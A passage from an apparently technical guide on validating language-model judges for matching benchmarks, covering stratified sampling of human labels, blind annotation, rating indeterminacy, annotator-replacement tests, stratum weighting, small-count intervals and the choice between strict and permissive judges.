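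The sample also has to include matches that the judge could have missed. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) checked several ways of deciding whether a film, toy or business recommended by a model exists in a catalogue. For each recommendation, the annotator saw a few catalogue entries and marked the one that was the same item, if any. In an early round, the entries came from the matching program that the study was checking. When the program missed the right entry, the annotator couldn't see it, so the program's estimated recall was exactly 1.0 on the catalogue where it made the most mistakes. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a separate search index. Similarly, a benchmark that has people check only the pairs the judge accepted can measure the judge's precision but not its recall.

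The sample should include outputs from every kind of model being tested. Weak models may produce vague headings more often, and strong models near misses, so a judge that is accurate on outputs from one may be inaccurate on outputs from the other. A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. Ravikumar could test for this because the sample covered all four recommenders, one of which, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the judge. The judge understated the share of real items by 4.1 points for Claude's recommendations and by 3.9 points for the others. On the toy catalogue, where the judge made the most errors, the sample had only 14 of Claude's recommendations, too few to tell whether the judge favoured them.

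In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a script with a fixed random seed draws the items, so nobody can pick them by hand. For each tested model, the script spreads the items evenly over the judge's output levels, and then over scientific fields and types of task. One level occurred on only about two tasks, so the researchers merged it with the neighbouring level. They warn that the agreement figures apply to the sample, not to the benchmark's raw output.

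The validation sample should exclude pairs that helped to tune the judge's prompt, as well as the example pairs in the criterion. Chamoun and colleagues used the development set for prompt design and judge calibration as well as for the human check, and they don't say whether the same pairs served both purposes. Splitting by target contribution is safer than splitting by pair. Pairs from one target share reference items, so a prompt adjusted to some of them may do well on the rest only because of that overlap.

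### Dividing the labels among the strata

The simplest plan is to label the same number of pairs in every stratum. The classical alternative is *Neyman allocation*, which dates from 1934. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, it assigns labels in proportion to the size of a stratum times the standard deviation within it. With a budget of *L* labels, stratum *h* receives

*n*ₕ = *L* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *N*ⱼ*S*ⱼ

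where *N*ₕ is the number of pairs in the stratum, *S*ₕ is the standard deviation of their human labels, and the sum runs over all the strata. For yes-or-no labels with a share *p* of matches, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). It is largest when half the pairs are matches and zero when all the labels are the same. A stratum therefore earns labels by being large or by being mixed. This is how three plans would divide 60 labels in the invented benchmark:

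| Stratum | *N* | *S* | *N* × *S* | Neyman | Proportional to size | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear matches | 300 | 0.30 | 90 | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| Disagreements | 500 | 0.46 | 229 | 14 | 3 | 15 |
| Partial matches | 1,200 | 0.22 | 262 | 16 | 7 | 15 |
| Clear non-matches | 8,000 | 0.05 | 399 | 24 | 48 | 15 |
| Standard error of the base rate | | | | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |

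All three plans improve on a simple random sample of 60, which has a standard error of 2.8 points. Equal allocation comes close to the optimum here and doesn't require knowing *S* in advance. It is also more useful for measuring the judge's recall, because it yields about 19 true matches, compared with about 10 under Neyman allocation and three under proportional allocation. Neyman allocation is optimal for estimating an average over all pairs, such as the base rate, whereas recall is an average over the matches alone.

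The standard errors don't show a problem with the largest stratum, the clear non-matches. A sample of 24 of these pairs has a 94% chance of containing no true match. If it does contain one, that pair represents about 333 of the stratum's 8,000 pairs and adds 3.3 points to the estimated base rate. Only a much larger sample, or a way to split the stratum further, would solve this.

Neyman allocation requires an estimate of *S* before any labels are available. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) takes this estimate from the judge. If the judge gives an item a probability *s* of receiving a positive label, the working variance is *s*(1 − *s*), and every stratum gets at least two labels. This minimum is a sensible precaution because an overconfident judge would make the strata look more uniform than they are. *TS-Neyman* instead updates its estimates as labels arrive. It repeatedly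 draws a plausible set of standard deviations and chooses the next item to label from the stratum that looks most useful under that draw, so it keeps sampling strata whose variability is still uncertain. Strata can also be formed from the judge's confidence alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sorts the items by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size.

Estimates of how much work stratification saves vary widely. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), sampling the strata at different rates reduced the number of human reviews by at most 12.9% compared with using one rate for all. This largest reduction came in a favourable case, where the judge predicted human ratings well in one stratum (*R*² = 0.8) and badly in the other (*R*² = 0.1).

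Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, report that stratified sampling reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 85%. Their judges rated how relevant documents were to search queries, and the aim was to estimate the average gap between the judge's rating and a human's. The judge's own label was the best single basis for strata and predicted the judge's mistakes better than the model's probabilities did. With Llama 3.1 8B on one collection, random sampling needed 1,045 human labels for a sufficiently precise estimate, while sampling from three strata based on the judge's label needed 246. On another collection, the same approach reduced the number of labels needed by between 12% and 29%.

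Their results for Cohen's κ are less encouraging. On the collection with the largest savings, stratifying increased the number of labels needed to estimate κ, from 1,298 to 1,782 for Mistral 7B with three strata. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to a lopsided division, with over 85% of the items in a single stratum. They sampled in proportion to stratum size, so the small strata filled slowly. A benchmark that compares every prediction with every reference item is similarly lopsided, so proportional sampling probably won't help with κ there.

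### Labelling blind and independently

Annotators should not see the judge's verdict. An annotator who is unsure about a pair may adopt the verdict, which would raise the judge's measured agreement on the hardest pairs, where the check matters most. The annotation sheet should also leave out the name of the tested model, as it did in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*. Pairs from different strata should be mixed together, because a sheet sorted by stratum reveals the verdicts when the strata depend on the judges' outputs.

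Ravikumar admits that the labelling form in the catalogue study displayed the judge's verdict. A second round of labelling hid the verdict for 59 of the 201 items to test whether it had influenced the labels, and 56 of them (94.9%) received the same label. However, the second form also changed some of the catalogue entries on offer, and all three differences involved the changed entries. With so few items, the test had only a 35% chance of detecting an effect of ten points. Ravikumar concludes that the two sets of labels agree closely but that anchoring remains possible. Hiding the verdict from the start would have prevented labellers from anchoring on it.

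Annotators should also work separately until they have labelled every pair. They can then discuss their disagreements and agree on a final label for each, which is called *adjudication*. If they confer earlier, nobody can measure how often they would have agreed on their own, and a judge's score is hard to interpret without that figure.

In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a study of question answering, three trained annotators scored 1,994 answers against references as wrong, partly right or right. The average κ between two annotators was 0.801, and several of the 54 language models given the same task had a κ of about 0.80 with the humans. A judge at that level disagrees with people about as often as they disagree with each other, so there would be little point in requiring a κ of 0.95.

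A judge's agreement with people is comparable to people's agreement with each other only if both are measured against one person's labels. A majority vote or an adjudicated label contains less noise than one person's label, so a judge can agree with it more often than two people agree with each other, even if the judge is no better than they are. Chamoun and colleagues avoid this by comparing each judge with both annotators separately and averaging the results. The two judges agreed with a human on an average of 80% and 83% of the pairs, while the humans agreed with each other on 90%.

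### When several labels are reasonable

Two careful annotators can disagree without either making a mistake when the criterion allows more than one reasonable label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Most validation studies still make annotators choose one label, and that choice depends on habit as well as on how they read the item.

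An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), models this step by step. Each rater has a *response set*, the labels they consider reasonable for a pair. When forced to choose, the rater picks one of them with some probability. Suppose 40% of annotators think only "match" fits a certain pair, and 60% think "match" and "partial" both fit. If annotators in the second group pick "match" a quarter of the time, the share of "match" labels is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. A judge with the same 40/60 split that picks "match" nine times out of ten when both labels fit would label the pair "match" 94% of the time, so the forced labels would wrongly suggest that it interprets the pair differently.

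Scoring judges against a single human label can rank the worse judge first. In an invented example of 100 pairs, 60 have one correct label and 40 could reasonably be labelled either "match" or "partial". The human majority chooses "partial" on all 40. Judge A does the same but mislabels ten of the other 60. Judge B labels all 60 correctly but chooses "match" on the 40. Scored against the majority label, A gets 90% and B gets 60%. If any reasonable label counts as correct, A still gets 90% but B gets 100%.

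Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking annotators to mark every label they consider reasonable (a "response set") instead of forcing them to choose one. They tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, and the judges that ranked first under the usual forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. When there are only two labels, adding a "maybe" option for cases where both fit captures the same information.

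For a matching judge, the problem is narrower than this suggests, partly because SciPaths counts both "partial" and "no match" as non-matches. Only an annotator's doubt about whether a pair is a full match can affect the score.

A tie-break rule also changes which judge should be preferred. If the criterion requires the lower label when in doubt, then "partial" is the right label for the 40 doubtful pairs. Judge B's more lenient labels are then wrong and would inflate the benchmark's scores, even if each one seems reasonable alone. Response sets are still worth collecting in a pilot round, because they show which parts of the criterion leave annotators in doubt, but the criterion should settle most of those cases before the main check.

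### Testing whether the judge can replace an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a statistical test for whether a judge's agreement with human annotators is close enough to the annotators' agreement with each other. The test needs at least three annotators, and Calderon et al. find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that annotator agree with the rest. Suppose three annotators label a pair "match", "match" and "partial", and the judge labels it "match". With the third annotator left out, the judge wins because it agrees with both of the others, while the third annotator agrees with neither. With the first left out, the judge and the first annotator each agree with one of the remaining two, and this tie counts for both.

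For each annotator, the test compares the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the annotator with the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance is included because human labels cost more, so a slightly worse judge may still be better value. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for testing several of them.

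The result can depend on the size of the allowance. In an invented check with 60 pairs, the judge does better than a certain annotator on 6, worse on 12 and equally well on 42. The judge therefore does at least as well as the annotator on 80% of the pairs, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 90%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge does not beat the annotator, because the difference could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.08). With an allowance of 0.3, it does (*p* is about 0.003). It would also beat the annotator at 0.2 if the same proportions held over 200 pairs, so a failure on a small sample may only mean that the sample was too small.

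*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that compares AI code review comments with a known bug. The judge labels each comment as a hit on the bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. Two software engineers and a technical director independently labelled 60 comments. The judge matched their majority label on 71.7% of the comments, while pairs of experts agreed on 48% to 75%.

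The judge's 71.7% is near the top of the human range, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 71.7% is agreement with a majority and the human figures are agreement between individuals. The judge's highest agreement with a single expert was 72%, with the expert whose labels were closest to those of the other two.

The test result depended on the allowance:

| Allowance ε | Experts the judge beat | Result |
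|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | 0 of 3 | fails |
| 0.3 | 2 of 3 | passes |
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | passes |

Pereira and colleagues conclude that the judge is a justified substitute for an individual expert with an allowance of 0.3 or more for the cost of expert labelling. But Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 as a rule of thumb for trusted experts, and less when annotators agree poorly. At 0.2, the judge beats none of the experts. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, but in their own experiments nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset once the allowance exceeded 0.3, so a pass at 0.5 is weak evidence. Researchers should fix the allowance before they see the results, for the same reason that they should fix the cut-off for a match.

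All 60 comments in the sample came from just one of the benchmark's nine review systems, which wrote about 1,600. Pereira and colleagues argue that 60 is enough because the result levels off when they test random subsets of 50 or more. But any two subsets of 50 drawn from the same 60 comments share at least 40 of them, so they would give similar results even if the 60 were unrepresentative. The test also uses all three labels, while the benchmark's main score, the share of known bugs that a system finds, depends only on the hits. Most of the judge's mistakes were hits that it labelled as valid suggestions, which would tend to lower that score.

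*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the test, ties the allowance to how much the humans disagree. It repeatedly draws a panel of at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.785, as in SciPaths, disagreement is 0.215, so the judge may lower agreement by only about 0.02. SciPaths would need a third annotator to run the test. The annotators no longer have to label the same items, which suits large projects where each person labels only a few.

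About 100 items were often enough in their experiments, and 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed with the default prompt. When human agreement is low, the rule of thumb from 2025 calls for a smaller allowance, while *AltRA-Test* automatically produces a larger one. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2.

A judge that passes either test can still distort a benchmark if most of its mistakes go in one direction, as they did for the judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law*.

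## Turning sample counts into error rates for the whole benchmark

Stratified sampling over-represents matches and difficult pairs, so precision and recall computed directly from the sample's labels may differ substantially from their values on the whole benchmark.

Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. If doctors send most patients with a positive screening test for a definitive examination, but few of those with a negative one, most of the cases the test missed stay hidden and its sensitivity looks too high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to evaluations in which people check only some of a language model's answers. Multiplying each stratum's match rate by the number of pairs in the stratum, then adding up the results, corrects the bias.

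### Weighting the strata

A hypothetical benchmark has 10,000 pairs and two judges, one strict and one permissive. The permissive judge accepts every pair the strict one accepts, plus 400 more. Researchers draw 15 pairs at random from each of four strata, and people label them.

| Stratum | Pairs | Matches in 15 labels | Estimated matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both judges accept | 300 | 14 | 300 × 14/15 = 280 |
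| B: only the permissive judge accepts | 400 | 6 | 400 × 6/15 = 160 |
| C: both reject, at least one says "partial" | 900 | 1 | 900 × 1/15 = 60 |
| D: both say "no match" | 8,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 21 of 60 | 500 |

A label from A stands for 20 pairs, and a label from D stands for 560. The unweighted figures ignore this difference:

| Measure | Permissive, unweighted | Permissive, weighted | Strict, unweighted | Strict, weighted |
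|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20/30 = 0.67 | 440/700 = 0.63 | 14/15 = 0.93 | 280/300 = 0.93 |
| Recall | 20/21 = 0.95 | 440/500 = 0.88 | 14/21 = 0.67 | 280/500 = 0.56 |
| Specificity | 29/39 = 0.74 | 9,240/9,500 = 0.97 | 38/39 = 0.97 | 9,480/9,500 = 0.998 |

Recall falls for both judges because the one match in C now counts for 60. The strict judge's precision stays the same because all the pairs it accepts are in one stratum, so the weight cancels out. The largest change is in the permissive judge's specificity. It wrongly accepts 10 of the 39 non-matches in the sample, but only an estimated 260 of the 9,500 in the benchmark. (A specificity of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds, since those 260 pairs are still 37% of everything the judge accepts.)

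Weighting can also change which judge looks better. In the sample, Cohen's κ is 0.63 for the permissive judge and 0.69 for the strict one. After weighting, the values are 0.72 and 0.69. Researchers have to estimate the four cells of the table for the whole benchmark and compute κ from those, because κ is not an average and they can't compute it in each stratum and add up the results. Merlo and colleagues warn that formulas meant for a simple random sample can give biased estimates or invalid intervals here. The formula they use for κ requires strata based on the judge's own labels, so strata defined by two judges would need another method, such as the bootstrap described below.

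In general, the estimated match rate for the benchmark is

*p* = Σ (*N*ₕ / *N*) × (*k*ₕ / *n*ₕ)

where *N*ₕ is the number of pairs in stratum *h*, *N* is the number in the benchmark, and *k*ₕ is the number of matches among the *n*ₕ labelled pairs.

Poorly chosen strata make the weighted estimate less precise, but they don't bias it. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence, which is often too high, and simulated thousands of partial checks. The weighted estimates centred on the model's true accuracy of 80.5%.

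However, random selection within each stratum is essential. Choi and colleagues also work out what can be concluded from the labels without it. In the invented example, 21 pairs are known matches, 39 are known non-matches and 9,940 are unlabelled, so the share of matches could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.6%. Only the random draw justifies treating the unlabelled pairs as similar to the labelled ones. If someone picked the 15 "clear non-matches" by eye, weighting them by 8,400 would magnify the bias in that person's choices.

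A check at Meta shows that weighting can also raise recall. In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a feature of the social network Threads that lets people ask for more or less of a topic in their feed. A language model judges whether a post is relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to the request. The researchers drew 300 of the 48,876 judged pairs of requests and posts for human labelling, and 296 had enough evidence to label.

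| Judge's label | Pairs in the log | Pairs drawn | Humans said "relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 32,526 | 90 | 84 |
| Partial | 14,138 | 120 | 76 |
| Irrelevant | 2,212 | 90 | 16 |

In the sample, the judge accepted 84 of the 176 relevant pairs, a recall of 0.48. Weighting the three groups by their sizes in the log gives a recall of about 0.77. The sample figure is lower because accepted pairs make up two-thirds of the log but less than a third of the sample. In most matching benchmarks, the judge rejects nearly all pairs, so a sample with many accepted pairs overstates recall.

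### When a large stratum shows no matches

The weighted recall of 0.88 in the invented example depends on stratum D containing no matches, and the evidence for that is just 15 labels. If a share *r* of the pairs in D were matches, the chance of drawing none in 15 would be (1 − *r*)¹⁵, which falls to 5% when *r* reaches 18%. The sample is therefore compatible with about 1,500 missed matches in D, three times the estimated total for the whole benchmark.

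| True match rate in D | Missed matches in D | Chance of finding none in 15 | Permissive judge's recall | Strict judge's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 84 | 86% | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 420 | 46% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 18% | 1,512 | 5% | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The higher rates in the table are unlikely if both judges are any good, but the labels don't rule them out. We know little about either judge's recall.

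Other results depend less on D. Neither judge accepts anything in D, so precision doesn't depend on it, and the permissive judge's specificity stays at about 0.97 in every row. The ratio between the two recalls doesn't change either, since the strict judge finds 280 true matches for every 440 that the permissive one finds, however many both miss. The sample is therefore more reliable for comparing the judges than for estimating how many true matches either one misses.

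The usual standard error doesn't reflect this problem. Each stratum adds its squared share of the benchmark times *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to the variance, where *p* is its observed match rate. D adds zero because its 15 labels were all the same, so the formula treats the match rate for its 8,400 pairs as known exactly. The resulting standard error for the base rate is 0.8 points, which gives an interval of roughly 3.4% to 6.6%.

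Choi and colleagues also derive a bound from Hoeffding's inequality that holds whatever the true rates are. In this example, it guarantees only that the estimated base rate is within 30 points of the truth, with 95% probability. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, but almost all of its uncertainty comes from D, which is indeed the source of the problem.

The direct solution is to label more pairs in D. If 100 labels contained no match, the 95% upper limit would fall to 3.0%, or about 250 missed matches. If 300 labels contained no match, it would fall to 1.0%, or about 83 missed matches. The permissive judge's recall would then be at least 0.75, if the estimates for the other strata are right. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* labels without a match is 3/*n*.

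Equal allocation, which came close to the optimum in the earlier invented benchmark, can do much worse. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, its estimates of GPT-5.5's accuracy from 200 labels had a typical error of 4.56 points, compared with 2.46 for proportional allocation and 2.41 for Neyman allocation. Most answers were in a few large strata, which equal allocation sampled too lightly. A matching benchmark also needs labels from its small strata to measure precision, so a sensible plan might keep 15 or more labels in each and put the rest into D.

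A similarity screen can make the labels in D more informative. A program scores how close in meaning the two texts in each pair are, for example with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that can be compared. The highest-scoring pairs become a separate stratum. Suppose the 600 most similar pairs form D1 and the other 7,800 form D2. People label 60 pairs from each and find three matches in D1 and none in D2. D1 then contains an estimated 600 × 3/60 = 30 missed matches, which lowers the permissive judge's estimated recall from 0.88 to 440/530 = 0.83. A random sample of 60 from all of D would have had only about a one-in-five chance of including any of those 30.

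Ignoring D2 is risky even after the screen. With no matches among 60 labels, the match rate there could still be as high as 4.9%, or about 380 matches. If the researchers skip D2 because the screen found little similarity, their recall estimate assumes that the screening program rates every match as similar to the reference. The program is most likely to miss paraphrases that share few words or ideas with the reference, and the judges may well have missed the same ones.

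Another possible screen is to select the rejected pairs for which the judge's confidence was low, but this will miss any matches it rejected with high confidence.

### Intervals for small counts

The textbook interval for a rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the strict judge's precision of 14/15, it runs from 0.81 to 1.06, although precision can't exceed 1. If none of the 15 labels is a match, the interval has zero width.

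The *Wilson interval* avoids both faults. It contains every true rate at which the observed count would not be surprising. For an observed rate *p* in *n* labels, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 14/15, this gives 0.70 to 0.99. The interval extends further below the observed 0.93 than above it because a proportion cannot exceed 1. The table shows the intervals for all four invented strata.

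| Stratum | Labelled matches | Wilson interval for the match rate | Matches this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 15 | 70% to 99% | 211 to 296 |
| B | 6 of 15 | 20% to 64% | 79 to 257 |
| C | 1 of 15 | 1% to 30% | 11 to 268 |
| D | 0 of 15 | 0% to 20% | 0 to 1,713 |

(The 18% limit given earlier for D is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. An exact two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% there, reaches 22%.)

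Based on the last column, the next labels should go to D first, but C is also uncertain enough to matter. If C contained 268 matches instead of 60, the permissive judge's recall would fall to 0.62 even with none in D. Combining the worst ends of all four intervals would be too pessimistic, though, because the true values are very unlikely to all be that bad at once.

### Published checks that need weighting

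*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tests whether language models can predict the next change a user will request to a text or program written by a chatbot. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, decides whether a predicted request asks for the same edit as the real one. One annotator, who couldn't see the verdicts, labelled 50 cases the judge had accepted and 50 it had rejected. The annotator found that 46 of the accepted cases and 3 of the rejected ones were matches. The paper reports a recall of 46/49, or 0.94.

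That figure would hold for the benchmark if the judge accepted half of all cases. If it accepted 10%, then 1,000 cases would include 100 × 0.92 = 92 matches that it accepted and 900 × 0.06 = 54 that it rejected, so recall would be 92/146 = 0.63. In the benchmark's actual results, the judge accepts at least one of a model's five suggestions in 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the model.

| Share of cases accepted | Matches accepted per 1,000 | Matches rejected per 1,000 | Recall |
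|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the labelled sample) | 460 | 30 | 0.94 |
| 47% (best model) | 432 | 32 | 0.93 |
| 25% (average of eight models) | 230 | 45 | 0.84 |
| 10% (weakest model) | 92 | 54 | 0.63 |

A recall of about 0.84 is therefore a better estimate for the eight models together. If the annotator compared only each model's top suggestion with the real request, the corresponding acceptance rate is 13.5%, and recall is 0.71. The rows for single models are less certain, because they use the same 6% rate of matches among rejected cases for every model. The rate is probably lower for a weak model, in which case the judge's recall on that model's suggestions is above 0.63.

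The published interval of 0.84 to 0.98 is also too narrow for the benchmark. It is the Wilson interval for 46 out of 49, which treats those 49 matches as a random sample of all matches. But recall depends mainly on the three matches among the 50 rejected cases. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 50 is 2% to 16%, so with 25% of cases accepted, recall could be from 0.65 to 0.94, before allowing for uncertainty in precision. The precision of 46 out of 50 does not need correcting for the overall mix of accepted and rejected cases.

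Missing group sizes are a bigger obstacle in *LeMat-Synth* (Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues, 2025), a database of material synthesis procedures that language models extracted from scientific papers. To compare the extractions with experts' notes, the researchers had to match different names for the same material, such as "HA" and the chemical formula for hydroxyapatite. A string rule handled the easy cases. A language model then proposed further matches and rated its confidence in each. An expert checked some of the model's decisions against the papers.

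| Model's decision | Checked | True matches | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, high confidence | 19 | 19 (100%) | 83% to 100% |
| Match, medium confidence | 19 | 15 (79%) | 57% to 91% |
| No match proposed | 13 | 4 (31%) | 13% to 58% |

The third row, unlike the perfect score in the first, is evidence about recall. It suggests that a substantial share of the candidates the model passed over were matches. How much this lowers recall depends on how many candidates it passed over. In an invented example with 100 correct proposals and 20 candidates passed over, the model would miss about 6 matches, for a recall of 0.94. With 200 passed over, it would miss about 62, and recall would be 0.62. A check like this only needs the sizes of the three groups to give an estimate for the whole dataset.

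Chamoun and colleagues also computed their judges' precision and recall directly on the stratified sample of 60 pairs. Gemini Flash has a precision of 0.652 and a recall of 0.977, compared with 0.900 and 0.614 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper doesn't report the stratum counts, so readers can't weight these figures for the whole benchmark.

A rough calculation shows how much the recall estimate could change. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own predictions on the test set form about 3,600 pairs with the reference items, and as a judge it accepted 173 of them as matches. If its precision in the sample carries over, about 156 of those are true matches. Its recall then depends on how many of the other 3,400 or so pairs are also matches. If 1% are, recall is about 0.82, and if 5% are, it is about 0.47. The published 0.614 corresponds to just under 3%. A few dozen labels among the clear non-matches are too few to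 tell these rates apart reliably. The evidence that Flash accepts more of the true matches than Pro does is much stronger than the evidence for either judge's recall figure.

### Pairs from the same task are not independent

Wilson intervals assume that labels are independent. Pairs from one task share a target description and often a reference item, so one ambiguous reference item can cause several mistakes. A common approximation to the number of independent labels is the total number of labels divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of labels per task and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same task. If 60 labels come from ten tasks, six from each, and ρ is 0.2, they give about as much information as 30 independent labels, and the interval should be about 1.4 times as wide as for 60 independent labels.

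A *bootstrap by task* accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. A program draws tasks at random from the sample, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample. Each time it draws a task, it includes all of that task's labelled pairs. It then computes each stratum's match rate from the new set, multiplies the rate by the known stratum size, and records the resulting precision and recall. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values for each measure form its interval.

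Lederbauer and colleagues measured how much this matters when comparing judges' quality scores with experts' scores. Each judge had 75 to 93 scored materials, but these came from only 19 or 20 papers. The standard error of Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the experts was 0.088 when they resampled single materials and 0.149 when they resampled whole papers. Across the four judges, treating materials as independent understated the standard error by 15% to 41%. With the correct standard errors, the differences between the judges' agreement scores (0.07 to 0.28) are too uncertain to rank the judges with confidence.

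Researchers can avoid much of the problem by sampling at most one pair from each task. The 296 labelled pairs in the Threads study came from 296 different users. SciPaths has only 50 development targets, so a sample of 60 pairs must include some from the same target.

The bootstrap only resamples answers already in the sample, so if all 15 from D are non-matches, it will always estimate zero matches there. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when none of the 89 accepted posts was irrelevant. They used an exact interval for that count, whose upper limit was a rate of 4.1%, and kept the bootstrap for the others. For the invented benchmark, the researchers could bootstrap the recall twice, once with no matches in D and once with the match rate in D at its upper limit, and publish both results.

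These intervals also depend on the human labels being correct. In the Threads study, two raters chose the same label only 67.7% of the time, and an extra rater settled most of the disputed pairs. Measured against the final labels, precision was 0.944, with an interval of 0.888 to 0.989. The researchers also used a statistical model to infer labels from the six original raters, allowing for some being stricter than others. Measured against those labels, precision was 0.880, with an interval of 0.789 to 0.952. Labeling more pairs would narrow both intervals, but the gap between the two estimates comes from disagreement about what counts as relevant.

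## Choosing between a strict and a permissive judge

Error rates alone aren't enough to decide which of two judges to use. Chamoun and colleagues compared their two candidates with the human labels on the 60 stratified pairs, then chose Gemini 3.1 Pro over the more permissive Gemini Flash.

### The two SciPaths judges against humans

The published measures are enough to reconstruct the underlying counts. Each annotator labeled 22 of the 60 pairs as matches, so the judges' precision and recall imply that Flash accepted 33 pairs and Pro accepted 15. The table includes half pairs because the counts are averaged over the two annotators.

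| | Gemini Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, humans say match | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| Accepts, humans say no match | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Rejects, humans say match | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Rejects, humans say no match | 26.5 | 36.5 |

Flash accepts 18 more pairs than Pro. On balance, this gains 8 true matches and adds 10 false ones. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the measure:

| Measure | Gemini Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Better judge |
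|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.800 | 0.833 | Pro |
| Precision | 0.652 | 0.900 | Pro |
| F0.5 | 0.698 | 0.823 | Pro |
| Cohen's κ | 0.610 | 0.615 | about equal |
| F1 | 0.782 | 0.730 | Flash |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 0.977 | 0.614 | Flash |
| Youden's J | 0.675 | 0.574 | Flash |

F0.5 is a variant of F1 that counts a false positive four times as much as a false negative. A researcher who picked the measure after seeing this table could justify either judge.

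The sample is also small. These are rough Wilson intervals, which treat the 60 pairs as independent:

| Measure | Gemini Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| Specificity | 0.54 to 0.82 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Precision | 0.48 to 0.79 | 0.66 to 0.98 |

The gaps in recall and specificity are clear. The precision intervals overlap, partly because Pro accepted only 15 pairs. The differences in the combined measures are even less certain. If Flash accepted every pair that Pro did, the difference of 0.10 in J has a standard error of about 0.12, and the difference in accuracy is two pairs out of 60. These labels are therefore enough to conclude that Pro is stricter, but not to tell which judge is better by accuracy, F1 or J.

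### Testing the reason for choosing Pro

Chamoun and colleagues chose Pro because false positives inflate the scores, and their metric is meant to be strict. The case for strictness is stronger in use than in the sample of 60 pairs, because non-matches outnumber matches by less than two to one in the sample but many times over in use. The invented benchmark of 10,000 pairs introduced earlier has 500 matches and 9,500 non-matches. Wrongly accepting another 1% of the non-matches adds 95 false matches, while missing another 1% of the matches loses only 5.

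Flash wrongly accepted 30% of the non-matches in the SciPaths sample. At that rate, it would accept almost 2,900 false matches in the invented benchmark, nearly six for every true one. Its real rate must be much lower, because the sample is full of near misses and Flash accepts only about 8% of the pairs from Gemini 3.1 Pro's test-set predictions. But even at a rate of 3%, it would accept 285 false matches.

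The argument leaves out the matches that Pro misses, which were 39% of the total in the sample. Missed matches lower the scores just as false ones raise them. In the invented benchmark, the permissive judge accepts 260 false matches and misses 60 true ones, so it reports 700 matches instead of 500. The strict judge accepts 20 false matches and misses 220 true ones, so it reports 300, an underestimate as large as the permissive judge's overestimate.

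We can't tell which of the two SciPaths judges gives scores closer to human scores without knowing the sizes of the strata. Pro is a sound choice for avoiding inflated scores, but it may not be the more accurate judge.

### Choosing by purpose

The better judge is often the one whose typical mistakes work against the conclusion that the researchers want to draw.

| Purpose | More harmful mistake | Judge to prefer |
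|---|---|---|
| Show that a model has a capability | false acceptance | strict |
| Show that models lack a capability | missed match | permissive |
| Rank models | mistakes that favour some models | depends on error rates and noise |
| Collect matched pairs as training data | false acceptance | strict |
| Remove copies of test questions from training data | missed match | permissive |

The main conclusion of the SciPaths paper belongs in the second row. Chamoun and colleagues report that current models recover only a small fraction of the experts' lists, but Pro, as the judge, misses over a third of the matches, which lowers the models' scores and so favors this conclusion. Their second run, with Flash as the judge, is stronger evidence, because the best model's F1 was still only 0.331.

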